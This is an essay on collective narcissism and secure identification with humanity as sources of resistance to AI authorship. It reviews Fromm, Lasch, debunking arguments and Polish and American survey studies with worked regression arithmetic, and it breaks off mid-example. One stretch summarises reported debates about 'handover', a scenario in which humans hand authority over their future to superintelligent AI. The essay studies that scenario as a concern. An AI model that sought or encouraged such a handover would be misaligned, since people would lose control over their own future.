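# Collective narcissism and secure identification with humanity in attitudes toward AI authorship

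## The two attachments and the question about AI authorship

Collective narcissism is the belief that one's group is exceptional and deserves special recognition that others withhold. Social psychologists contrast it with secure identification, a confident, positive attachment to one's group that does not depend on others' recognition. They have used the contrast mostly to study how people feel about their nations. It may also help in studying attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI), which now writes stories and proves theorems, and could take over decisions that people have always made for themselves. Many people want humans to keep making their own art and deciding their own future, and that wish could grow out of either attachment. Whether its origin should affect how seriously anyone takes it is a philosophical question, but answering it requires some psychology.

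Suppose a town council plans to let an AI system set the yearly budget, and two residents, Colin and Ruth, speak against the plan. Colin cannot bear the thought of a machine outdoing people at work they have done for centuries. He complains that the newspapers gush over the software and that nobody thanks the treasurers whose old ledgers were used to build it. Ruth accepts the software's sums but thinks the townspeople should decide how to spend the town's money, even if the machine would spend it better.

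Colin and Ruth would vote the same way, so we have to change the plan to see how they differ. If the council keeps the decision in human hands but publishes figures showing that the software would have done a better job every year, Ruth is satisfied and Colin is resentful. If instead the software sets the budget in secret, the mayor signs it, and the whole country admires the town for its wise human council, Colin might well come to accept it. Ruth would think this worse than the original plan, because the townspeople have lost the decision and do not know it.

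### Two ways of being attached to a group

Psychologists call the group a person sees as "us" the in-group, and a group the person sees as "them" an out-group. The boundary between them depends on the situation. Football fans who jeer at each other during a club match may cheer together when the national team plays. For Colin and Ruth, the in-group is humanity, and the closest thing to an out-group is AI.

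Golec de Zavala (2024), in *Authoritarians and "revolutionaries in reverse"*, describes collective narcissism as the belief that the in-group deserves special treatment and recognition but does not get them. The belief combines a claim to greatness with a grievance, so it excludes people who think everybody knows their country is the finest on earth, as well as people who think foreigners look down on their country but do not mind. Golec de Zavala adds that collective narcissists care more about others recognising the group as better than about the group actually excelling. Cichocka (2016), in *Understanding Defensive and Secure In-group Positivity*, distinguishes collective narcissists, who are preoccupied with their country's image, from nationalists, who are largely concerned with its dominance over other countries.

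Cichocka calls this attachment defensive because she thinks people form it to make up for feeling that they have little control over their own lives. In her account, they depend on the group's greatness, so they need outsiders to keep confirming it and they take slights hard.

Secure identification lacks this dependence. Cichocka illustrates the difference with an example from American politics. In 1961, John F. Kennedy asked Americans to consider what they could do for their country. Donald Trump, in his first presidential campaign, promised a country that allies would respect and adversaries would fear. Both men talked about making the United States better, but success in Trump's version depends partly on how foreigners behave. A slogan is weak evidence about anyone's psychology, and Cichocka uses these two only to convey the idea.

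A secure attachment to a group can be intense, and it can include both pride and criticism. Ruth may love her town and consider its last three budgets a disgrace. Psychologists use the term in-group satisfaction for being glad and proud to belong to a group. Collective narcissists often report this too, so researchers usually measure secure identification as the in-group satisfaction that remains after statistically removing its overlap with narcissism.

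The definition of secure attachment matters when the group is humanity. Under Jackson and Smith's 1999 definition, which Golec de Zavala includes in a table of related concepts, a securely attached person has strong emotional ties to the group but no strong sense of sharing a common fate with it or of competing with outsiders. Ruth would have trouble meeting that definition if her group were humanity instead of her town, because anyone who worries about humanity losing control of its future has a strong sense of common fate. Under Cichocka's definition, an attachment is secure if it doesn't depend on recognition, so Ruth's qualifies. "Secure" in this sense describes how a person holds an attachment, not whether the attachment is wise.

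### A poem and a government

"AI authorship" can mean, narrowly, that AI rather than a human produces a creative work such as a poem, song or painting. More broadly, it can mean that AI makes the decisions that shape humanity's future.

The wide sense became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Supporters draw an analogy with self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person.

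Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that this was his position. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the matter to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central ruler might decide faster but that this would not justify giving up self-government. He also complained that the reporting conflated AI governing a society with AI carrying out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

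Most of the work AI takes over is of that middling kind, between writing a poem and running a government, and the critics Mills describes fear that enough small delegations will add up to a large one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes how that could end, in what people in the AI industry call "handover", where humans survive and live in comfort but no longer set the direction of their civilisation. Teslo's objection applies even if nobody is poor, ill or mistreated.

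Far more people have opinions about AI-made pictures than about handover, and pictures are much easier to study, but a dislike of AI art need not carry over to decisions about the future. Someone who dislikes an AI-made painting can hang a different one, but a town's budget binds everyone who lives there. Readers may also want a poem to put them in touch with another person's experience, in which case a machine author changes what they get from it, while a flood barrier holds or fails regardless of who designed it. Credit is also unusually important in the arts, where the name on the cover is much of the reward, so hurt feelings about recognition are likely to surface there. A person who recoils from AI poetry could be moved by such feelings, by worry about poets' incomes or by a dislike of being fooled, and none of these settles who should set taxes. The inference would be stronger if evidence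 showed that the same underlying feeling about humans and machines drives both reactions.

### Rank, recognition and agency

Phrases like "human pride" cover several things that a person might value. One is humanity's rank as the most intelligent or capable kind of being. Another is recognition, meaning that others acknowledge that rank. A third is agency, meaning that humans together decide and bring about their own future, whether or not they are the most intelligent beings.

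Humans can lose rank without losing agency. Computers have outplayed the best human chess players for decades, yet humans still write the rules and decide who may enter a tournament. Humans could also have comfort and affection without agency. Mills quotes Elon Musk's remark that after superintelligence humans will be "like pet Labradors". A Labrador may be greatly admired, but it does not choose where the family lives.

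People arguing about AI seldom distinguish claims about humanity's rank from claims about who is in charge. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots. Dominion implies both that humans rank above everything else that lives here and that they are in charge, and a listener who rejects the theology might still accept the second claim.

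In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman connect agency and rank. They want humanity to keep control over its own future, which is a matter of agency, so they favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which is a matter of rank. If people cannot keep control of something vastly more capable than themselves, then rank matters as a means to agency, and a worry about being outdone need not be vanity. Colin could make the same argument. To test whether he meant it, one could ask whether he would drop his complaint once human control was secure.

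Ruth's view also has careful defenders, at least in science. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, but argue that people should still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for them. They compare this to an election. An AI that could predict the result with certainty could not replace the vote by announcing the winner, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They think the same is true of an AI that knew exactly which research the public would want.

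Their second, more practical reason for keeping humans involved is that somebody has to check systems whose reliability and aims nobody can yet confirm independently. They grant that this reason would weaken if researchers solved that problem and could prove it, while the argument from self-determination would not. Ruth's attachment to agency has the same two parts. Insofar as she wants people in charge as a safeguard, better machines and better tests could in time satisfy her. She would still want people to run their own affairs for its own sake, and that wish is harder to defend.

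Insisting on human-led research would also lead to avoidable deaths if AI working alone would find a cure years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that society may use a treatment before anyone understands it, and that speed may come first in an extreme emergency, but they concede that this doesn't remove all of the harm. Similarly, Ruth owes the patients of the town's clinic an explanation if the machine's budget would have kept the clinic open.

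### Discrediting a belief by its cause

Someone might dismiss Colin's view by saying that he holds it only because his pride is hurt. Philosophers call a worked-out version of this move a debunking argument. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives it two premises. The causal premise identifies what explains a person's belief. The justification premise is that this cause is "off track", meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth on the matter. If both hold, the person is not justified in the belief.

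Kahane's example is a doting mother who believes that whatever her son does is admirable. Her belief comes from her fondness, which would have produced the same belief if he had done the opposite. Her fondness is therefore no guide to how he behaves, and her belief is unjustified. It may still be true. The son may be a fine young man, and his teacher, who has watched him all year, may have good reason to think so.

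The argument is easy to overuse, because most beliefs have some cause that is irrelevant to their truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have come to believe the theory of relativity if he had been a more gifted musician, but that is no evidence against the theory. A cause that doesn't track the truth undermines a belief only if it explains the belief in a way that leaves no room for better influences. Someone who first adopts an idea out of vanity may later find good reasons for it, and if those reasons now sustain the belief, the vanity no longer counts against it.

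Debunking can also apply to both sides of a dispute. People who want to hand decisions to AI may have motives of their own, such as profit or relief from responsibility. By Castro's account, Amodei accused unnamed rival executives in the November quarrel of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" in their talk of human control. If he was right, that is a reason to doubt their sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether humans should stay in control.

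Applied to Colin, the argument would be that he believes humans should keep setting the budget because he needs to see humans recognised as exceptional, and that this need would have produced the same belief whether or not it mattered who set budgets. He would therefore not be justified in holding it. (The argument has to target a belief, because a wish is neither true nor false.) Ruth holds the same belief, but the argument doesn't apply to her because her belief has a different cause.

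The selective debunking claim holds that debunking undermines a defensive attachment to human authorship, like Colin's, but not a secure one, like Ruth's. For Colin, this requires that a need for recognition explains beliefs like his and that no better reasons support them. It is easier to overlook that Ruth's conviction also has causes, perhaps a democratic upbringing or an inherited loyalty to her own kind. These causes aren't better guides to the truth just because they are less embarrassing than Colin's. Kahane points out that debunking does the most damage where people run out of reasons and fall back on intuition. Ruth would reach that point fairly soon if someone kept asking her why self-government is worth a worse budget.

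Most of the evidence on the two attachments comes from nations, with some from universities and other human groups, and psychologists have no established scale for collective narcissism about humanity as a whole. A nation's neighbours can give or refuse it respect, but it is not obvious who could refuse respect to humanity, unless AI systems or the people who admire them count. Colin's resentment is directed mostly at newspapers, which humans have traditionally written.

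## Erich Fromm on pride in humanity, 1963–1964

Before anyone measured narcissism about nations, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm asked what would happen if people felt it about humanity. Fromm (1900–1980) left Germany in 1934 and later became an American citizen. He gave his answer in a 1963 lecture to psychoanalysts in Göttingen, Germany, and in *The Heart of Man* (1964). He lectured from notes on the book's manuscript, and the transcript, *Bemerkungen zum Problem des Narzissmus* (Fromm, 2022), was published long after his death.

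Fromm took the term "narcissism" from Sigmund Freud, who explained it as sexual energy that a person directs at himself. Fromm dropped the sexual theory but kept the idea of a powerful drive. By his definition, a narcissist is interested only in what belongs to himself, and everything else seems grey and barely real to him. He told his audience about a patient who rings a doctor, hears that there is no appointment until next week, and objects that he lives only five minutes away. The doctor explains that this doesn't change her schedule, and the patient repeats his objection. Fromm thought everybody has some narcissism, because people who gave themselves no special importance would not fight to survive. In large amounts, it makes them unable to cooperate, which also endangers their survival.

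### From the self to the group

In the lecture, Fromm remarks that someone who is poor, ill and uneducated would have to be quite mad to admire himself. But if he identifies with a group, he can admire his nation, race or religion instead, and share in its glory at no material cost. *The Heart of Man* adds that a society unable to provide for most of its members has a reason to encourage this. Fromm's examples are the lower middle class in Nazi Germany and poor whites in the American South, who had little hope of a better life but could tell themselves that they belonged to the finest people on earth.

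Fromm told the Göttingen audience that narcissism grows as life gets more wretched. He said this could be shown empirically, but he gave no figures. His two examples fit the theory but don't show how common such narcissism is among poor people compared with comfortable ones. Cichocka has more recently proposed a similar idea, that people turn to a defensive attachment to a group when they lack control over their own lives.

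Group narcissism is also harder to notice than individual narcissism. A man who announced that he and his family were the only clean, clever and honest people in the world would strike his neighbours as unbalanced, but they might praise his patriotism if he said the same about the nation. Fromm's explanation, quoted from the book in *Narcissism, Humanism, and the Revolutionary Character in Erich Fromm's Work* (Cheliotis, 2010), is that most people call a belief reasonable when enough others share it. They accept the flattering belief because everyone around them holds it, and look for reasons afterwards. Foreigners may see the distortion easily because the belief insults them.

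People who depend on such a belief take criticism of it as an attack. Fromm thought that an individual usually becomes depressed when his grand picture of himself collapses. A group is more likely to become enraged, because its members support one another and none of them is hurt as badly as he would be alone. Fromm pointed to people ready to kill and die because somebody has desecrated a flag. Cheliotis quotes his view that the group must crush the offender for such a wound to heal.

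The other effect is poor judgement. Fromm's example in *The Heart of Man* is the French army before the First World War, whose official doctrine held that it needed little heavy artillery and few machine guns because French courage and the bayonet would be enough. German machine guns then killed French soldiers in enormous numbers. Fromm doesn't show that vanity was the main reason for the misjudgement, but a flattering belief about the national character could plausibly keep people from considering whether they needed more machine guns.

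### A table and a Moon flight

Fromm thought some forms of narcissism were less dangerous than others, and he called it benign when it attaches to something a person does. A carpenter may think far too highly of his tables, but to make one he has to pay attention to the wood, and a bad joint will fail whatever he thinks of himself. He also knows that other people make tables. His work keeps him attentive to the world outside himself, which limits his vanity.

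Malignant narcissism attaches to what a person is or has, such as good looks, wealth or birth. No work he has to do corrects it, and he must inflate his opinion of himself further after each disappointment. Fromm applied the same distinction to groups. A group proud of something it is trying to make has to take an interest in the thing itself, while a group proud of its own splendour or past achievements need not. Fromm acknowledged that most groups mix the two.

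Benign narcissism is different from secure identification. Fromm's distinction concerns what people are proud of and whether anything corrects them, while secure identification concerns whether they need other people's recognition. Suppose Colin, the resident who resented the budgeting software, had kept the town's accounts himself for thirty years. His pride would be benign in Fromm's sense because it would be in his work, and he could see whether the columns added up, but he might still need recognition and be furious that nobody had thanked him.

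In the Göttingen lecture, Fromm applied the distinction to modern technology. Freud had remarked that Copernicus wounded humanity's self-love by moving the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin by placing humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis by denying that people were fully masters of their own minds. Fromm agreed, but he thought that people had responded by shifting their narcissism to the nation and to technology, and that it was as strong as before.

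In 1963, before anyone had traveled to the Moon, Fromm told his audience to distinguish sharply between a craftsman's pride in his table, or a musician's in his playing, and a nation's pride in a Moon flight. He said most citizens contribute nothing to the flight but care intensely about which country gets there first. He compared them to American football and baseball fans who never play but lose three nights' sleep when their team is beaten.

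Fromm's distinction between benign and malignant narcissism is awkward for many people who take pride in human authorship, because most of them have never written a novel or composed a song. Someone who says that "we" wrote *War and Peace* is speaking rather like a sports fan who says that "we" won on Saturday. He can take pride in Tolstoy's greatness without doing anything himself, and he has no failed chapters of his own to remind him how hard novels are to write. His pride is also malignant by Fromm's criteria because *War and Peace* is a past achievement. A working novelist who dislikes AI fiction may be just as vain, but her daily work reminds her how hard writing is.

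The comparison is a little unfair to readers, because Fromm's corrective is contact with the work, and close readers have some of that. It is even less fair to people who care about authorship in the wide sense, because voters, jurors and parents all help shape how people live, even if each one's share is tiny. When Ruth speaks against the council's plan, she is doing a small part of the work she wants humans to keep, unlike a neighbour who boasts about self-government but never votes.

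Participation can also be a sham. In *The Heart of Man*, Fromm describes people who identify with a powerful person or group and so gain "the illusion of acting" (quoted in Cheliotis), when they only submit to those who act. He was writing about violence and submission to leaders, but the phrase also fits the town whose mayor secretly signs the machine's budget, where citizens would be as proud as ever of governing themselves.

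In 1963 Fromm already thought that individual achievement was becoming rare outside the crafts and a few professions such as his own. If he was right, pride in what people make was already losing the contact with work that kept it in check. On his theory, an AI that took over more of the making would leave fewer people who make things and more spectators, who might defend human creativity more angrily because they had so little to do with it. This extrapolation from Fromm concerns only their pride, and people who have never written anything may have other reasons for wanting novels by people.

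### Humanity as the object

Fromm gave the lecture less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. He said that small groups had once been able to despise each other at a distance, but that the threat of nuclear war had tied the fates of all nations together. He expresses the same fear throughout the last pages of the chapter on narcissism in *The Heart of Man*, where he looks for a solution.

Fromm begins with what seemed to him the easiest step, which Cheliotis quotes: "Even without reducing narcissistic energy in each person, the object could be changed." If people thought of themselves first as citizens of the world and took pride in humanity's achievements, their narcissism would turn to the whole species instead of one of its rival groups. Schools could encourage this by teaching world history rather than the glories of one country.

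Fromm wanted this pride to be benign, so he added that humanity must have shared tasks. He suggested fighting disease and hunger together and spreading knowledge and art to all peoples. International bodies such as the United Nations could represent the species and give it its own symbols and festivals. A "day of man" would replace the national holiday as the highest holiday of the year.

Fromm thought none of this would work without political change. Nations would have to give up part of their sovereignty to a stronger United Nations and settle their conflicts peacefully. He also called for universal disarmament, arguing that people who fear annihilation by another bloc will not become less narcissistic about their own. He believed lessons in humanism would have little effect if social and economic conditions stayed as they were.

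Fromm thought pride in humanity could make narcissism, a dangerous passion, less harmful for the time being, but his deeper aim was to reduce narcissism itself. He found the same aim in all the great humanist religions. The Old Testament commandment to love the stranger, for example, concerns someone outside one's family and nation, whose only claim to that love is being human. A person who could follow it would no longer need to think humanity wonderful in order to care about it.

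The Moon flight is a problem for Fromm's proposal, because an American who contributed nothing to it is a spectator whether he takes pride in it as an American or as a human being. Textbooks about the species' triumphs would encourage pride in past achievements, which Fromm thought dangerous in a group. He meant the common tasks to prevent this, but a campaign against a disease also has many more onlookers than workers. The proposal looks better for tasks in which very many people take part, but he doesn't say how to arrange that.

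Fromm also took it for granted that humanity had no rival. He argued that a narcissistic group looks for confirmation of its greatness, which it may get by humiliating a weak minority or, if none is available, by conquest. Pride in a nation is dangerous because there are always other nations to turn against. Humanity as a whole would have no such target, which is presumably why Fromm thought that so much could be gained without making anyone less narcissistic. He did not consider whether animals might serve as the weak group, and in 1964 he had no reason to ask what would happen if people came to see a machine as a competitor.

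Foreigners can tell a nation that it is deceiving itself, even if its people seldom listen. If all humans shared a flattering belief about humanity, there would be no outsiders to contradict them. Fromm hoped that scientific habits of thought would provide some of this correction, and humans such as Copernicus and Darwin did wound humanity's self-love.

### Lasch's objection

In *The Narcissistic Personality of Our Time*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Culture of Narcissism*, the American historian Christopher Lasch dismissed Fromm's account as moralizing in medical language. He complained that Fromm had stretched "narcissism" to cover every kind of vanity in individuals and every kind of prejudice and fanaticism in groups, until it meant little more than the opposite of the brotherly love Fromm recommended. Lasch also thought Fromm had lost sight of what clinicians knew, that narcissism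 has more in common with self-hatred than with self-admiration. He wrote that groups have always thought well of themselves and badly of others, and that "nothing is gained by giving these qualities a psychiatric label".

If he is right, calling Colin a narcissist shows that we dislike his attitude but doesn't explain what causes it. A debunking argument of the sort Kahane describes needs a cause, so the label could not support one.

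Cheliotis quotes an earlier book by Fromm that partly answers the criticism about self-hatred. In it, Fromm says that the selfish person loves himself too little and in fact hates himself. But Fromm distinguished selfishness from narcissism, so the passage doesn't settle the matter. Rainer Funk, who edited Fromm's lecture, concedes in an afterword that the theory was still unfinished in 1963 and 1964, and he refers readers to the books of the 1970s. He argues that Fromm's wider view of the self leads naturally to an account of narcissism as protection against feeling worthless. That account is much closer to the clinical picture Lasch had in mind, but it is more an admission that *The Heart of Man* needed more work than a defence of the book.

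Fromm has a better answer to the charge that he merely renamed ethnocentrism. His account of groups makes testable claims that ethnocentrism alone doesn't imply: that people with little satisfaction in their own lives are more prone to group narcissism, that they respond to insults with rage, and that those who do the work themselves are less carried away. An ethnocentric villager, for example, may think his village is the best in the world and still laugh, rather than feel hurt, when strangers disagree.

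Still, Lasch was right that Fromm used the word "narcissism" loosely. In the lecture, Fromm applies it to a woman's hours at the mirror and to her later hypochondria, to people who boast and to people who torment themselves with guilt. If both self-praise and self-reproach count as signs of narcissism, it is hard to see how anyone could show they were free of it. Testing the claims about groups requires a narrower definition, which the psychologists who later built a questionnaire on this tradition had to supply.

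## How psychologists separated collective narcissism from secure identification, 2009–2020

In 2009, Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and colleagues published *Collective Narcissism and its Social Consequences*, which provided the narrower definition that Fromm's claims needed and introduced a questionnaire, the Collective Narcissism Scale. Over the next decade, psychologists used the scale to separate collective narcissism from secure identification. Their conclusions about secure identification depend on a statistical adjustment that is easy to misread.

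### A questionnaire about "my group"

The researchers started from existing questionnaires about individual narcissism, mainly the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, and replaced the self with the group. For example, an item about insisting on the respect due to oneself became "I insist upon my group getting the respect that is due to it". Some items, such as one about enjoying looking in the mirror, had no group equivalent.

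In late 2005, 263 students at an American university answered 23 such items about their own country. The researchers kept the nine that correlated best with one another and that expert advisers thought closest to the concept. They dropped "My group is extraordinary" because the experts found it too similar to existing items about national pride. Most of the remaining nine concern what outsiders owe the group or fail to see in it, such as "My group deserves special treatment" and "The true worth of my group is often misunderstood". Participants rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

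This choice of items partly answers Lasch's complaint that Fromm had put a psychiatric label on ordinary conceit, because the proud villager who laughs when strangers disagree would score fairly low. The American students averaged 3.18, a little below the midpoint. In this research, "collective narcissists" are people who score higher than others in the same sample, not people with a diagnosis.

People can fill in the scale for any group they care about. When the researchers let a sample of Polish students choose a group, the students applied the items to Poles, Catholics, students of a private university and people of low social status, but not to humanity.

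### Insults and retaliation

Psychologists already had several scales for aggressive kinds of group loyalty, so the new one had to predict something that they did not. Among the American students, collective narcissism overlapped heavily with blind patriotism, which is uncritical idealisation of one's country, and with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. It overlapped less with right-wing authoritarianism, which combines submission to established authorities with hostility to people who defy them. The correlations were 0.58, 0.53 and 0.38. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 one score is no help in predicting the other.)

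All these attitudes went with support for American military force. When Golec de Zavala and colleagues put them into one statistical model, collective narcissism still helped predict that support, as well as how much danger students thought the United States was in and how unwilling they were to forgive other groups. Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and Bilewicz report in *The paradox of in-group love* (2013) that the link between collective narcissism and support for the Iraq War also holds after controlling for nationalism and glorification of the country. But Cichocka reports a correlation of 0.78 between glorification and collective narcissism in one sample of Polish students, which makes it hard to be sure that the two scales measure different attitudes.

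A study in Mexico separated collective narcissism more clearly from support for hierarchy and authority. In 2006, researchers surveyed 202 students about the wall the United States was building along the border. Those who scored higher on collective narcissism were more likely to see the wall as an insult to Mexico and to favour a boycott of American companies. Students who favoured hierarchy or authority were less likely to hold either view. The correlations were small, at about 0.2 for narcissism, but they fit the idea that collective narcissists care more about their group's image than about hierarchy or authority.

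Cichocka also describes experiments that tested Fromm's claim about rage. American participants read an invented interview in which a British student either praised or criticised the United States. Participants who scored higher on collective narcissism were more inclined to confront or hurt British people, but only after reading the criticism. They did not show this hostility toward Germans or New Zealanders in either case. Strong identification with the United States did not by itself produce this pattern.

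Collective narcissism also differs from individual narcissism. The two correlated at only 0.27 among 92 Black and White British students. Students high in individual narcissism were more prone to anger and aggression toward the people around them, while those high in collective narcissism about their ethnic group were more likely to side with it against the other group.

### Why pride in a group seemed to predict nothing

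When reviewers averaged the results of many studies, they found almost no relationship between how much people value their group and how hostile they are to outsiders. But social identity theory, an influential account from the 1970s, implies that people who value their group more should be more hostile. According to the theory, people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups and may belittle outsiders to protect it.

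Golec de Zavala and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the usual measures of attachment mixed two things with opposite effects. A person who agrees that she is glad to be Polish might be quietly content or might want the world to acknowledge Poland, and demand that it does. If contentment goes with tolerance and the demand goes with hostility, their effects would roughly cancel out. Statisticians call this a suppression effect, in which a relationship appears, strengthens or changes sign once they control for an overlapping variable.

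The arithmetic is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that narcissism correlates 0.30 with hostility, that in-group satisfaction correlates 0.05 with hostility, and that narcissism and satisfaction correlate 0.60 with each other. The 0.05 suggests that being glad to belong has almost nothing to do with hostility. But satisfied people also tend to be more narcissistic, so we need to know what satisfaction adds among people who are equally narcissistic. Regression, a method for predicting one score from several others, gives an estimate. With two predictors, the weight of the first is

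β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two predictors with hostility, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For narcissism this gives (0.30 − 0.05 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.36), which is 0.27 / 0.64, or about 0.42. For satisfaction, with the roles swapped, it gives (0.05 − 0.30 × 0.60) / 0.64, which is −0.13 / 0.64, or about −0.20.

We can also work backwards to see where the 0.05 came from. Suppose someone's satisfaction is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above the mean. Her narcissism will tend to be 0.60 standard deviations above the mean. That adds 0.60 × 0.42, or about 0.25, to her predicted hostility, and her satisfaction subtracts 0.20, which leaves 0.05.

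In this example, people who are glad to belong are still, on average, very slightly more hostile than everyone else. The −0.20 applies only when we compare people with the same level of narcissism.

The 2013 paper reports the same pattern in five real samples. Four concerned nations, and the fifth concerned a London university, whose students rated exchange students from three rival universities. The paper gives its regression weights in the units of each questionnaire, which makes them hard to compare. For instance, the weights are 0.18 and −0.16 in the Polish national sample, but 3.89 and −2.90 in the London sample, which used a hundred-degree scale. The last two columns of the table give comparable values for all five samples, calculated by applying the formula above to the published correlations.

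| Sample | Positive attachment measured as | Narcissism with hostility | Attachment with hostility | Narcissism with attachment | Weight of narcissism | Weight of attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 Polish students | Collective self-esteem | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| 81 British students | National identification | 0.23 | −0.11 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| 974 Polish adults | National identification | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.33 | 0.32 | −0.14 |
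| 267 Polish students | Constructive patriotism | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | −0.20 |
| 241 London students | University identification | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.18 |

In every sample, the raw link between attachment and hostility was too weak to distinguish from chance, but it became reliably negative once the researchers controlled for narcissism. This pattern held even though they measured attachment in several ways and hostility toward several groups. The effects were modest, with narcissism and attachment together accounting for roughly 5 to 12 per cent of the variation in people's hostility.

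In the sample where researchers measured constructive patriotism, a love of country that welcomes criticism, they also measured blind patriotism, a belief in one's country right or wrong. Blind patriots were somewhat more hostile to Jews, Germans and Russians, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for collective narcissism. Blind patriotism did not seem to make people hostile unless they also felt that others failed to appreciate their country.

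### Low self-esteem, lost control and bad moods

Among the American students in 2005, the raw correlation between collective narcissism and self-esteem was 0.002. It should have been negative if Fromm was right that group narcissism makes up for an unsatisfying life, since collective narcissists would then tend to think poorly of themselves.

Golec de Zavala, Federico and colleagues (2019), in *Low Self-Esteem Predicts Out-group Derogation via Collective Narcissism*, argued that in-group satisfaction was hiding the link between low self-esteem and collective narcissism. People who think well of themselves tend to be satisfied with their groups, and people who are satisfied with their groups tend to score higher on collective narcissism. This could cancel out a direct tendency for low self-esteem to increase collective narcissism.

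The researchers surveyed 853 Polish adults twice, eight weeks apart, to test whether self-esteem predicted later collective narcissism or the reverse. They removed the overlap between narcissism and satisfaction with the group each time. People with lower self-esteem in the first survey had slightly higher narcissism in the second than their earlier scores would predict, with a coefficient of −0.10. Higher self-esteem predicted greater satisfaction, with a coefficient of the same size. Narcissism in the first survey did not predict later self-esteem, which counts against the idea that resentment about the group lowers self-esteem. An experiment with 253 people, in which the researchers used exclusion by an out-group to lower self-esteem, also supported the view that low self-esteem contributes to collective narcissism.

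Cichocka emphasizes control instead. In two experiments, Americans recalled events they either had or had not been able to control, then answered questions about their country. Those who recalled a lack of control scored higher on collective narcissism, especially after the researchers adjusted for ordinary identification. In a six-week study of 398 Polish adults, a low sense of control predicted later collective narcissism, but collective narcissism did not predict a later low sense of control. A sense of control and secure identification seemed to reinforce each other.

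Self-esteem and control are hard to separate because people who feel in control of their lives usually also think well of themselves. The 2019 paper reports a correlation of 0.61 between them, and control no longer predicted collective narcissism after the researchers adjusted for self-esteem. In *Superficial in-group love?* (2020), Marchlewska, Cichocka and colleagues suggest that both accounts could be right if gaining control raises self-esteem, which then reduces the need for a glorious group.

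They also give a reason for caution about the idea of compensation. In their survey of 1,007 Polish adults, the raw correlation between control and collective narcissism was −0.004, so people higher in collective narcissism did not tend to feel less in control of their lives. A negative relationship appeared only after they adjusted for identification with Poland, and even then the weight was just −0.09.

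The evidence about mood is stronger. In *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Are Associated With Different Emotional Profiles*, Golec de Zavala (2019) asked 570 Poles and 778 Americans about their emotions. Collective narcissists in both countries reported more negative emotions, such as hostility and guilt. The raw correlations were 0.13 in Poland and 0.22 in the United States, rising to 0.28 and 0.42 when adjusted for in-group satisfaction. Satisfied group members reported fewer negative emotions, with or without adjustment.

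The same paper shows that the adjustment can reverse a finding about collective narcissists. In another Polish sample, of 569 adults, people who scored higher on collective narcissism were slightly more grateful than others before adjustment (0.10) and slightly less grateful after it (−0.09). Describing the high scorers in this sample as ungrateful would be misleading, because the negative association appears only after adjustment.

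### Defending the image and leaving the country

If collective narcissists are attached to their group because it supports their self-worth, they might defend its reputation without doing much for the group itself. Marchlewska and colleagues tested this in their survey. They reminded participants of recent films about Poles who had mistreated Jews during and after the Second World War, then asked whether such films were malicious anti-Polish propaganda. To measure loyalty, they asked whether participants would leave Poland for good if they could earn much more in another European Union country.

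Collective narcissism correlated strongly with hostility to the films (0.52). Identification with Poland also correlated with hostility (0.35), but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for narcissism. People who felt close to other Poles and were glad to be Polish did not object to the films unless they also thought Poland was not getting the recognition it deserved. This is good evidence that a person can care about a group without being defensive about its image.

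Narcissists were less loyal to their group only after researchers adjusted for identification, a condition often dropped when the loyalty result is repeated. In the raw scores, narcissistic Poles were slightly less willing to emigrate than other Poles, with a correlation of −0.13 between narcissism and willingness to leave. When Marchlewska and colleagues adjusted for identification, which had a much stronger link with staying, the coefficient for narcissism in their model went from −0.26 to 0.38. Among people who feel equally close to Poland, those who are more narcissistic are more likely to say they would leave.

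That result is still interesting because it suggests that the narcissistic part of an attachment doesn't make people more likely to stay in their country. But it rests on a single question about taking a better-paid job abroad, which is an odd test of devotion. A mother who moves to Dublin to pay for her children's schooling may love Poland as much as anyone who stays. Cichocka reports a related pattern at work, where employees who were more narcissistic about their company were more likely to use colleagues for their own ends and to do things such as falsify receipts, which is a better sign of disloyalty than emigrating.

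The film results show how closely collective narcissism is tied to the group's image, and they make it more plausible that Colin would accept a budget secretly made by a machine if the human council got the praise. The emigration result adds much less support, and none of these participants was thinking about humanity.

### What a residual score can describe

Most of what psychologists know about secure identification comes from residual scores, which measure the attachment that remains once they remove its overlap with narcissism. In a 2006 article about aggression and psychopathy, Lynam, Hoyle and Newman warned that it can be hard to know what a variable still represents after researchers remove what it shares with another. Cichocka concedes a version of this problem, writing that because the same person can have both attachments, it may be difficult to tell which individuals are high in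 one and low in the other.

An invented example shows how serious this can be. Suppose again that satisfaction and narcissism correlate at 0.60, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. The secure residual is then a person's satisfaction minus 0.60 times her narcissism. Now take three residents of Ruth and Colin's town:

- Ruth is fonder of the town than most people (1 above average) and has average narcissism. Her residual is 1.
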